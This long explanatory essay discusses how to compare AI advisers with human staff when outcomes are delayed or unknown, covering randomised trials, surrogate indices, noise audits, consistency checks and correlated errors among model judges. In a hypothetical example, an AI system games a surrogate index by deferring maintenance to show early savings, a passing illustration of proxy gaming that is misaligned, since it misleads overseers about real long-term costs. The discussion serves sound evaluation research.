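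GPT-4o outperformed the best human players on most measures, including market value. But it was dismissed by the board sooner than the best students were, because it handled sudden shocks badly, such as the collapse in demand at the start of the pandemic. It had optimized the company for stable conditions, while the best students had kept more room to adapt.

Which side managed better depends on how a shareholder weighs growth against survival, so judging them still requires an agreed criterion. The simulation does remove uncertainty about what each side achieved, because everyone faced the same market and the program recorded every result. GPT-4o is long out of date, and a newer model might handle the shock differently.

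A simulated market responds according to formulas that its designers chose. Suppose a ministry's staff and an AI system disagree about whether screening or district clinics are the better choice, because they disagree about how many strokes a clinic prevents each year. A modeller who builds a simulated country to settle the argument has to enter that number himself. If he enters 2, screening comes out ahead, and if he enters 4, the clinics do. The adviser who wins has correctly guessed the modeller's number, which doesn't settle how many strokes a real clinic prevents.

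Games with invented countries avoid this problem because nobody mistakes their rules for evidence about real clinics. They test general skills such as reading a complicated situation and allowing for surprises. But the rules stay fixed, whereas a real government can change the law. Simple programs also control the opponents, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill in Freeciv may not transfer to opponents who adapt as people do. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a separate AI test based on the same game, states that good scores do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

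A simulation is therefore more useful for finding an adviser's faults than for certifying the adviser. If an AI system repeatedly ignores the risk of war in Freeciv, the ministry should check whether it also ignores the risk of a nurses' strike. A good record in Freeciv would be much weaker evidence that the system had judged the risk of a strike correctly.

### Drawing lots for the adviser

Real institutions cannot run the same district twice, but they can let chance decide who advises it. Suppose the ministry has to choose between screening and a clinic in each of 200 districts. It could draw lots, let the staff choose in 100 districts and the AI system in the other 100, and compare the results:

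effect = average result where the AI system decides − average result where the staff decide

Each district still shows the result of only one choice. But because the districts were assigned to the two groups at random, the groups are similar on average in wealth, disease and everything else, including things nobody recorded. The trial therefore estimates the average difference without filling in the missing outcomes, and without the assumptions about judges or case files that the bail studies relied on.

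A trial of this kind can waste most of its data, because districts where both sides would make the same choice don't show which side chooses better. Suppose the two sides agree in 80 per cent of districts, and the AI system's choice is better by 10 units on average in the rest. The average difference across all districts is then only 2 units, and detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many districts. The ministry should therefore ask both sides for a recommendation in every district and draw lots only where they disagree. If 100 such districts are enough, it would need recommendations for 500 districts to find them, whereas a trial that drew lots in every district would need about 2,500.

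Districts must also have little effect on each other. If patients from a district that chose screening use a new clinic in a neighboring district, the screening district will look healthier than it would have on its own. Drawing lots can't help evaluate a single national decision, because there is no second group for comparison.

### Business advice in Kenya

The best-known trial of AI advice on open-ended problems is *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues. They randomly gave 640 small business owners in Kenya either a standard business guide or access to a GPT-4-based mentor on WhatsApp, then tracked their revenues and profits for five months.

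On average, the mentor made no measurable difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15 to 20 per cent better with it, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8 to 10 per cent worse, though the figures vary between versions of the paper. An early version suggests that owners of the weaker businesses had asked for help with harder problems, but this comes from an exploratory analysis of their messages and is less certain than the main result.

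Graders who read only the mentor's answers could have missed this difference. Advice to advertise more may look sensible to an expert, but it may help a shop with spare stock and ruin one that is short of cash. A trial measures what happens to a particular person who receives the advice and decides how much of it to follow.

The average effect of zero would also have misled a government deciding whether to offer the mentor to everyone. The government could offer it first to owners with a record of good results and try something else for the others. But a finding about subgroups needs another trial to confirm it, since chance can make a treatment look good in one group and bad in another. Five months is also a short time to judge a business, because an owner who stops paying for repairs will report higher profits until something breaks.

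### Fewer rated errors, but patients no better off?

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a larger field study, compared expert ratings with patient outcomes. It tested AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit and warns of possible errors, but leaves the clinician to decide what to do. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, some to clinicians with the tool and others to clinicians without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, took part in the research.

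Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When the clinics later followed up with patients, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. This difference was not statistically significant.

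These results are compatible with a real benefit to patients. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a large fall in errors would change few outcomes. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference when the true rates are 4.3 and 3.8 per cent, a study would need answers from about 24,000 patients in each group, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The Penda study had fewer than 40,000 visits altogether.

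Some of the fall in errors may reflect more complete notes rather than better treatment, because the physicians judged the visits from written records, which the tool prompts clinicians to improve. The size of this effect cannot be determined from the ratings alone.

Even so, the error ratings are better evidence than an expert's preference between two documents, because the links between many medical decisions and their results are well tested. A physician who sees that a clinician prescribed the wrong drug for malaria has good grounds to call the error harmful without waiting for the patient to get worse. No comparable evidence links the features of a ten-year prevention plan to the number of lives it saves.

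### Advice and full delegation

In both Kenyan studies, a person received the AI system's advice and then made the decision. Neither study shows what would happen if the AI system decided alone. An invented example shows how far the two can differ. The staff and an AI system each choose between the same two options in 100 cases, with these results:

| | AI system right | AI system wrong |
|---|---|---|
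| Staff right | 45 | 15 |
| Staff wrong | 25 | 15 |

Working alone, the staff are right in 60 cases and the AI system in 70. Delegating every decision to the AI system therefore gains 10 correct decisions. If the staff see the AI system's advice, the result depends on what they do in the 40 cases where the two disagree. If they could always tell who was right, they would make 85 correct decisions. If they gave way whenever they were right and held firm whenever they were wrong, they would make only 45. Advice from the same AI system could therefore lose them up to 15 correct decisions or gain them up to 25.

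A trial that finds no benefit from AI advice may therefore have tested a good system whose users ignored it at the wrong moments. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An organisation might see that clinicians do better with an AI tool and conclude that it no longer needs the clinicians, although they may have been rejecting the tool's worst suggestions. To test the AI both as an adviser and as a replacement, researchers would need three randomly assigned groups: staff alone, staff with AI advice, and AI alone.

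The last group is hard to run as intended, because a hospital or ministry will rightly want someone to step in if the AI system is about to cause serious harm. But if that person overrules one decision in ten, the trial measures the AI system together with its supervisor. The results then apply to other organisations only if their supervisors are as good and have as much time. The researchers should at least record what the AI system would have done whenever it is overruled, so that readers can see how much the result depended on the supervisor.

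### Scoring an agent from inconclusive experiments

Some companies already let AI agents change software with little supervision, and an agent may test each change on users before keeping it. Many of these small experiments give no clear answer. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) presents a way to score such an agent without knowing which of its changes worked.

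Their target is the weighted number of correct decisions:

θ* = c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + c_Mθ_M

Here M is the number of decisions, θᵢ is 1 if decision i was correct and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is the decision's weight. If every weight is 1/M, the total is the share of correct decisions. Nobody observes the θs. A decision to change a website, for example, might count as correct if the change raised average use among all visitors, but the experiment includes only a sample of them.

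The evidence for each decision takes the form of e-values. An e-value is like the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against a claim, at odds that would give no expected profit if the claim were true. If the gambler ends up with 10, either the claim is false or something happened that had at most a one in ten chance. This holds even if the gambler stops whenever he likes, which matters because people often halt an experiment as soon as the result looks good or the agent seems to be doing harm. The usual p-values can become invalid when an experiment is stopped this way.

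Each decision has one e-value against the claim that it was correct and another against the claim that it was not. Suppose an agent has made two changes to the ministry's appointment system. For the first, the e-value against "it helped" is 30 and the one against "it didn't help" is 0.1. The experiment on the second change was useless, so both its e-values are still 1. There are four possible truths, and the gambler can bet against each one by splitting the stake equally between the two changes:

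| Possible truth | Gambler's winnings |
|---|---|
| Both changes helped | (30 + 1)/2 = 15.5 |
| Only the first helped | (30 + 1)/2 = 15.5 |
| Only the second helped | (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55 |
| Neither helped | (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55 |

At 90 per cent confidence, the method rules out every possibility in which the winnings reach 10. The last two possibilities remain, so at most one of the changes helped, and at most half of the agent's decisions were correct. The useless experiment widens this range instead of counting for or against the agent. This is partial identification again, but here better experiments can narrow the range.

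The method also allows for an agent that reacts to its own results. Suppose a good change looks harmful by chance, and the agent responds with a repair that makes things worse. The error in the first experiment led to the second decision, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence. Cho and colleagues show that in an example like this, a more flexible way of betting would miss the truth 14.5 per cent of the time, above its intended limit of 10 per cent. Their rule, which makes the same bets whichever possibility is under test, misses 4.5 per cent of the time.

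Cho and colleagues tried the method on two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model proposed up to 50 changes to speed up NetworkX, a free package for analysing networks. The researchers timed each version on randomly generated networks that neither model had seen, and stopped once the evidence was strong enough or after 150 timings. When a change counted as correct only if it cut the running time by at least 5 per cent, the estimated share of correct changes was at least about 15 per cent for Opus and at most 11 per cent for Haiku. These bounds are valid on average over repeated runs and could be wrong in any single run. The researchers present the result as a case study rather than a rigorous comparison of the models.

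No human programmers took part, but the mathematics also applies to human decisions. A company could put its engineers' changes through the same experiments and compare the two ranges. Both sides would have to start from the same version of the software, because later versions have fewer easy improvements left. The comparison would also favour whoever makes many small, safe changes, since the method counts only whether each change improves on the previous version. An engineer who spends the month on a redesign that doubles the speed would get credit for one correct decision, unless the company gave larger improvements more weight.

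Experiments on software finish in hours. The ministry could use this method for its appointment reminders, because it would know within a few weeks whether thousands of people had turned up. For stroke deaths, the agent would have finished making decisions years before there was any useful evidence about its first one.

### Predicting the long term from early results

To avoid waiting for a delayed outcome, researchers often use a surrogate outcome, an early result that stands in for a later one. Blood pressure after one year might stand in for strokes over ten. *The Surrogate Index* (2019), by Athey, Chetty and colleagues, sets out a general method for combining several early results into a single prediction of the later one.

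The method needs two sets of data. The first comes from the past and contains each case's starting characteristics X, its early results S and its final result Y. From these, researchers estimate the average final result for every combination of early results and characteristics:

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This prediction is the surrogate index. The second set comes from a new randomised trial, in which the final results are not yet known. The researchers calculate the index for every case in the trial and compare the groups:

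estimated long-term effect = E[h(S, X) | AI system decides] − E[h(S, X) | staff decide]

Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training experiment in California whose long-term results were already known. Researchers could have used employment figures from the first year and a half to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The standard error would also have been 35 per cent smaller than that of an estimate from the nine-year results, because the index leaves out much of the random variation in people's later careers.

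This method assumes that the early measures capture the whole long-term effect. The long-term outcome Y must be independent of who decided, once the early measures S and the starting point X are known. Two districts with the same starting point and the same early results must therefore have the same long-term prospects on average, whether the staff or the AI system made the choice. The link between early and late results must also be the same in the trial as in the past.

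Suppose a government wants to compare how well managers and an AI system run public buildings. In its records, five-year savings have usually been twice first-year savings, so the index is h(s) = 2s. In the trial, the managers save 3 million in the first year by renegotiating contracts. The AI system saves 5 million by putting off maintenance. The index predicts five-year savings of 6 million for the managers and 10 million for the AI system.

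Both predictions about savings are correct. But in the fifth year the neglected roofs and boilers cost 12 million to repair, which turns the AI system's gain of 10 million into a loss of 2 million. The managers, who ranked second on the index, are 8 million ahead. The trial measured the first-year effect correctly, and a larger trial would only have given the same wrong answer more precisely. The error of 12 million is the part of the long-term effect that doesn't pass through first-year savings.

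Medicine has a well-known failure of the same kind. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo in patients whose heartbeats had become more regular on the drugs. Sixty-three of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

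The government could repair its index by measuring the maintenance backlog as well as the savings. If past records show that every million of postponed work eventually costs 2.4 million, the index becomes 2s − 2.4b, where s is the savings and b is the backlog, both in millions. With savings of 5 million and a backlog of 5 million, it predicts 10 − 12 = −2, which is the correct loss of 2 million. But if earlier managers always kept up with maintenance, the records can't be used to estimate the cost of neglect. This is the positivity problem from the bail courts, where no method could estimate how people whom judges never released would have behaved.

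The problem is likely to be worse when an AI system makes the decisions. The ratio of two came from managers who saved money in the usual ways. A system that searches widely for first-year savings may find new ones, and the government cannot use the old ratio to judge them. If the developers also reward the system for a high index, that reward favors savings whose costs the index leaves out.

The ministry's index could be biased even if neither adviser tried to exploit it. Screening works mainly by finding and treating high blood pressure. The clinics would do some of that too, but would also treat diabetes and infections and catch some cancers early. An index based on blood pressure after one year would miss most of these other benefits and so favour screening, the staff's choice. Adding blood sugar and clinic visits would help if past data link them to deaths in similar districts.

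Athey and colleagues suggest checking the assumption against intermediate results. If the index is sound, a version built for the second or third year should predict the actual results for that year. The ministry should do this and keep following the districts in the trial for the full ten years, since that is the only way to learn whether its early measures were good enough to use next time. But a third-year check can only detect harm that has begun to show by then. In the public buildings example, the savings would have matched the prediction every year until the boilers failed.

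## Consistency and agreement as measures of judgment

Even a surrogate outcome takes months or years to arrive. The health ministry could learn something about its advisers much sooner by asking an adviser the same question twice, checking whether the adviser's answers can all be true, or counting how often different advisers agree. None of these tests requires an outcome, so the ministry can also use them on forecasts about the clinics it decided not to fund.

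### Noise audits

In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend that organisations measure the unwanted variation in their own judgments. In a noise audit, several professionals judge the same cases without consulting one another, and the organisation measures how widely their answers spread. The spread matters because it is one of the two parts of the error:

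mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error of the judgments, and noise is their standard deviation, so you need to know the right answer to calculate the bias but not the noise.

Suppose the ministry asks its staff and an AI system what the clinics would cost, and the true figure is 100 million. The staff's estimates average 100 million with a standard deviation of 10 million. Their bias is 0, so their mean squared error is 0² + 10², or 100. The AI system's estimates average 112 million with a standard deviation of 1 million. Its bias is 12 million, so its mean squared error is 12² + 1², or 145. The staff are more accurate, but an auditor who compared only the standard deviations would prefer the AI system.

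The audit also shows that the two averages are 12 million apart, so at least one side must be biased. With these spreads, the AI system would have the smaller error if the true cost were above about 101.9 million, and the staff would if it were lower. An auditor who doesn't know the true cost can't tell which side has the smaller error.

Noise is also easier to reduce than bias. If the ministry averaged 25 independent staff estimates, their error would fall from 100 to 4. Averaging 25 answers from the AI system would reduce its error only from 145 to about 144. A ministry that replaced its staff because of the audit would therefore be left with an error that averaging barely reduces.

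AI systems can give very consistent verdicts when the same question is repeated. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reports that AI judges checking whether instructions had been followed repeated their verdicts more than 99 per cent of the time, although their stated reasons varied a good deal. Repeating an identical question is an easy test, however. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports four models' verdicts on 2,939 everyday moral disputes and nearly 30,000 altered versions of them. Disputes on which a model's verdict varied between identical runs were more likely to get a different verdict after a change, but the correlation was only 0.23 to 0.49. A noise audit of an AI system should therefore also vary details that ought to make no difference, such as the order of the ministry's two programmes.

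The audit is hard to run on equal terms for officials and an AI system. An official remembers last week's answer and may repeat it to look consistent, but an AI system can answer again in a new session with no memory of its first answer. The audit also compares variation among different staff members with variation across repeated runs of one model.

### Consistent ratings from a bad rule

A judge who gives every proposal five out of ten has no noise at all. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index penalises this by asking whether a judge also distinguishes between cases. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau based it on a ratio that the statistician William Cochran had suggested:

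CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

The judge rates n cases r times each. Write xᵢⱼ for the j-th rating of case i, Mᵢ for the average rating of that case and M for the average of all the ratings. The two parts are:

discrimination = r Σᵢ (Mᵢ − M)² / (n − 1)

inconsistency = Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − Mᵢ)² / (n(r − 1))

In the following invented example, an official and an AI system each score three proposals twice. The shortest proposal is the best and the longest is the worst.

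| Proposal | Official's scores | AI system's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pages | 9 and 7 | 2 and 3 |
| 40 pages | 6 and 4 | 5 and 6 |
| 60 pages | 3 and 1 | 8 and 9 |

The official and the AI system both have a discrimination of 18. The official's inconsistency is 2, which gives an index of 9. The AI system's inconsistency is 0.5, which gives an index of 36, four times the official's. But the AI system simply gives longer proposals higher marks, and it ranks the proposals in the reverse of the correct order.

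A low index is more informative. When it is about 1, the differences between cases are no larger than random variation would produce, so the ratings don't help in choosing among them. But the judge may not be at fault, because the cases could be equally good.

### Answers that cannot all be right

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for contradictions among a model's answers. Each check is a rule about how the right answers to related questions must fit together. When a model breaks a rule, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

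In one test, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, using both their real records and altered versions in which the criminal record was better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. At least one of the two decisions must be wrong in each of these cases, whether or not the suspect would have reoffended.

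Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Yet in 0.09 per cent of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In a position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a move, but once Black had played it, the program lowered the chance to zero.

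A novice could spot these contradictions but would still lose to the program. A failed check therefore proves that a system made a mistake, but not that a person would have done better. To compare its staff with an AI system, the ministry would have to give both the same checks. The number of failures also depends on how thoroughly the examiner searches for them. When Fluri and colleagues searched deliberately for positions that would confuse the program, they found up to nine times as many serious contradictions as with random sampling.

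For forecasts, the rules come from probability theory. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten of them. The simplest is that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100 per cent. Suppose an AI system gives a 70 per cent chance that stroke deaths would fall by a tenth under the clinics, and in another session gives a 40 per cent chance that they wouldn't. If it bet at those odds, someone could sell it a bet on each outcome, each paying $1 if it won, for a total of $1.10. The seller would then pay out only $1 whatever happened. Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by this kind of guaranteed profit, which puts violations of different rules on the same scale.

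Another rule concerns conditional forecasts:

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

If there is a 50 per cent chance that screening attendance will exceed 60 per cent, and a 40 per cent chance that deaths will fall if it does, then the chance of both must be 20 per cent.

Paleka and colleagues checked whether forecasters that break these rules also forecast badly. They used AI models from 2024 and questions whose answers were already known. The table shows how strongly violations correlated with the Brier score. Since lower is better on both measures, a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

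| Check | 242 questions from forecasting sites | 1,000 questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency with the conditional rule was a good guide to accuracy on both sets. On the second set, however, forecasters that broke the simplest rule more often tended to be more accurate. Part of the link between consistency and accuracy probably reflects general ability, because stronger models do better on both. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, correlated 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so all ten consistency checks together were only slightly more informative than MMLU. The researchers tested few forecasters and excluded any that did worse than always answering 50 per cent.

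Consistency may also stop tracking accuracy once developers try to improve the consistency score. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything passes several of the consistency checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to follow certain consistency rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but not reliably on others, and their accuracy did not reliably improve.

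They have also written 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by 2028, which could show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years. Until then, the evidence comes from questions that were settled within months.

An adviser can pass every consistency check and still be wrong. If an AI system estimates that a clinic would prevent four strokes a year when it would really prevent two, its forecasts of deaths, hospital stays and costs can all be consistent with that error. An inconsistency does reveal a fault somewhere in the adviser's judgment, but passing the checks doesn't show that a decision is good.

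### Choices that fit expected utility

A similar test exists for choices. In standard decision theory, a person has a probability for each possible outcome and a utility, a number for how much they value it. They should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, published in July, measures how closely someone's choices follow this rule:

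P(choose option r) = exp(αηᵣ) / Σⱼ exp(αηⱼ)

Here ηᵣ is the expected utility of option r, on a scale where the worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, and the sum runs over all the options. The parameter α measures how sensitive the chooser is to expected utility. If α is 0, the choices are random. If α is 20 and two options are worth 0.6 and 0.5, the chooser picks the better one 88 per cent of the time. As α grows, that share approaches 100 per cent.

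Helzner tried the method on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models chose which insurance claims to send for investigation, and which gambles to take when some of the odds were unclear. He varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and collected about 300 choices at each level. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell as the temperature rose in both tasks, as it should if the measure works. With the gambles, the estimate of α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest.

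He found no clear trend for Claude in either task. In the insurance task, however, the experiment could reliably detect only a trend steeper than GPT-4o's, so the two models may not differ.

The method infers the chooser's beliefs and values from the same choices, and never checks whether the beliefs are true. An adviser who thought that blood-pressure pills cause strokes, and therefore always rejected screening, could have a very high α. Helzner therefore says that α can be used for comparisons within one experiment but does not measure rationality in general. An insurer with thousands of claims could use the method to find out whether a new AI system chooses more erratically than the old one, but the ministry's single choice between screening and clinics is far too little data for it.

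### Estimating error rates from agreement

Agreement between graders can be used to estimate their accuracy as well as their reliability. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each grader's error rate from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key.

A simple case shows how this can work. Three judges look at many proposals and say whether each is workable. Judge i is right in a share aᵢ of cases, whether the proposal is workable or not. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they make their errors independently, and cᵢ stands for 2aᵢ − 1, judges i and j agree in a share

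Aᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) = (1 + cᵢcⱼ)/2

of cases. Three judges have three rates of agreement, which is enough to solve for three unknown accuracies:

c₁² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)

Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree 74 per cent of the time, judges 1 and 3 agree 66 per cent of the time, and judges 2 and 3 agree 62 per cent of the time. Then c₁² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and the first judge is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 and 70 per cent for the other two. This assumes that the judges do better than chance, because accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent would produce the same rates of agreement.

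Dawid and Skene's full model lets each judge's error rates differ between kinds of case. A program can fit the model by provisionally treating the majority's answers as correct and estimating each judge's errors against them. It then gives the better judges more weight, revises the answers and repeats the process until the answers stop changing.

The model assumes that, once the true answer is fixed, one judge's verdict carries no information about another's. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) states this assumption when it applies the model to AI judges. Copies of the same AI model violate it. Suppose judge 1 is an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, and judges 2 and 3 are the same AI model under two names, right 70 per cent of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the expert 66 per cent of the time. The formula then estimates the copies' accuracy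 at 100 per cent and the expert's at 66 per cent, so an organisation that relied on it would rank its best judge last.

### Scoring shared information

Written advice rarely comes as a yes or a no. Peer-prediction methods score a report by its relationship to other people's reports, as reciprocal scoring does with forecasts. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, apply the idea to text. Instead of asking an AI judge which of two reports is better, they ask whether both seem to describe the same source. Some pairs really do, and others are random mixtures. The score is

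share of real pairs recognised + share of mixed pairs recognised − 1

If the judge recognises 80 per cent of the real pairs and 90 per cent of the mixed ones, the score is 0.7. Guessing scores 0. The method is hard to cheat in one respect, because an adviser who distorts what it knows can't increase the information its report shares with an honest report. This holds if the adviser only reworks its own information and doesn't coordinate with the others.

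The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write translations, summaries and peer reviews in about 30 ways, some faithful and others distorted or lazy. They then measured how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a faithful text paired with a distorted or lazy one. The figure was 70 to 77 per cent for translations and summaries, but only 54 per cent for peer reviews, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A peer review is more like advice to a ministry than a translation is, because two competent reviewers, like two competent advisers, can write about different things.

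The same difficulty could put human advisers at a disadvantage. For news articles, faithful AI summaries averaged 0.702 and human-written summaries averaged 0.636. AI summaries that invented a conspiracy theory scored 0.623, almost as high as the human ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the AI summaries and judged the pairs, so the human summaries may have scored low partly because they were unlike the rest.

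Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the method measures information shared with peers rather than correctness. They didn't test advisers that pad their reports with details other reports are likely to contain. Like reciprocal scoring, the method gives no credit for knowledge that only one adviser has, and it can reward advisers for sharing a mistake.

### Related models make the same mistakes

Few organisations would enter the same model twice by accident, but models from different companies also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences are related, for example whether one contradicts the other. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two models, k models provide about as much information as

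k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. On the main set of 1,000 questions φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99 per cent for independent judges. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people often disagreed too. Kohli also tried Dawid and Skene's model and votes weighted by accuracy, but they recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy the panel had lost through shared errors.

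On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Two forecasters who both say 50 per cent will make identical errors even if they reasoned independently, because their errors are measured against the same outcome. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

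More accurate models may make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a large comparison in which more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among recent models that judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By Kohli's formula, the three are worth about 1.4 independent judges, so if all three recommended clinics to the ministry, their agreement would add little to one model's opinion.

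Choosing more varied judges can reduce accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller, less accurate models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Statistical models can allow for errors that judges share, as in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). But two judges can agree because both know the answer or because they share a misconception, and it may be impossible to tell which from their votes alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing the judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers. The ministry has no such set for ten-year health programmes.

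## Deciding how much to delegate when the comparison is unresolved

A health ministry that can't find out whether its staff or its AI system gives better ten-year advice still has to choose whose advice to follow. Leaving the work with the staff is a choice too. One argument for handing it over has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Where institutions record outcomes, algorithms usually match or beat experts.
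2. Open-ended work draws on the same abilities.
3. AI systems therefore probably decide better there too.

### Do the narrow results carry over?

The 136 studies that Grove and colleagues pooled strongly support the first premise. But they tested formulas, while the system that recommended clinics to the ministry is a language model.

An experiment from 1970 suggests why formulas did so well. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built an equation for each clinician, based on how much weight that clinician gave to each part of the test. On new patients, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the equations removed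 the clinicians' inconsistency in applying their own rules.

Consistency is an advantage, but it doesn't help anyone come up with the idea of a tobacco tax or guess which regional health boards will stall. A language model may not be consistent either, since its answer can change with the wording of the question.

Kahneman and Klein also describe what an organisation needs before it can build and use an algorithm: confidence in its list of variables, a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. The ministry has no agreed criterion and hardly any similar cases, and conditions can change a lot in ten years. A language model can still write a recommendation, but the success of formulas under much better conditions is weak evidence that the recommendation is good.

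The second premise is doubtful even for people. Auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A financial analyst may know which companies will do well but not which shares are underpriced. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think most professionals have it.

Stronger AI models tend to do better on many different tasks, so a good record on scored tasks is some evidence that a model will do well on unscored ones. But when Liptay and colleagues compared two leading models, one forecast better after doing its own research and the other did better with ready-made summaries. In the study by Si and colleagues, AI research ideas lost their lead over human ones once researchers carried the ideas out.

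Suppose the minister is 95 per cent sure of the first premise and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the advantage carries over to ten-year programmes. If either fails, she doesn't know which side is better and gives each a 50 per cent chance. Her overall probability that the AI system is better is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.43 × 0.5, or 78.5 per cent. If she lowers the 60 per cent to 30, the result falls to about 64 per cent. The argument therefore deserves some weight, but how much depends on the chance that the advantage carries over, which nobody has measured.

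### Nobody has validated the staff either

A defender of delegation can reply that no evidence shows the staff choose well. This is a strong reply, and Kahneman and Klein's paper supports it. They think an expert's intuition should be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to contain useful cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders can often sense that a building is about to collapse, and some nurses recognise a serious infection in a newborn before the blood test shows it. Both have seen many cases and soon found out whether they were right.

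Officials who design ten-year programmes may see only two or three results in a career, and their confidence isn't evidence of skill. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. The training school's figures showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with good instincts, and Kahneman much of his studying errors, so their agreement makes the two conditions somewhat more credible.

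Philip Tetlock tested experts whose work is closer to the ministry's, in a study published in 2005 and summarised in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011). About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions about matters such as inflation, elections and wars. The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same, while formal statistical models did better than every expert.

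Tetlock found that the way experts thought mattered more than their qualifications or politics. Those he called "foxes", who drew on many kinds of evidence and often doubted themselves, did better than the "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. Even the foxes only sometimes beat the simple rule, and not by much.

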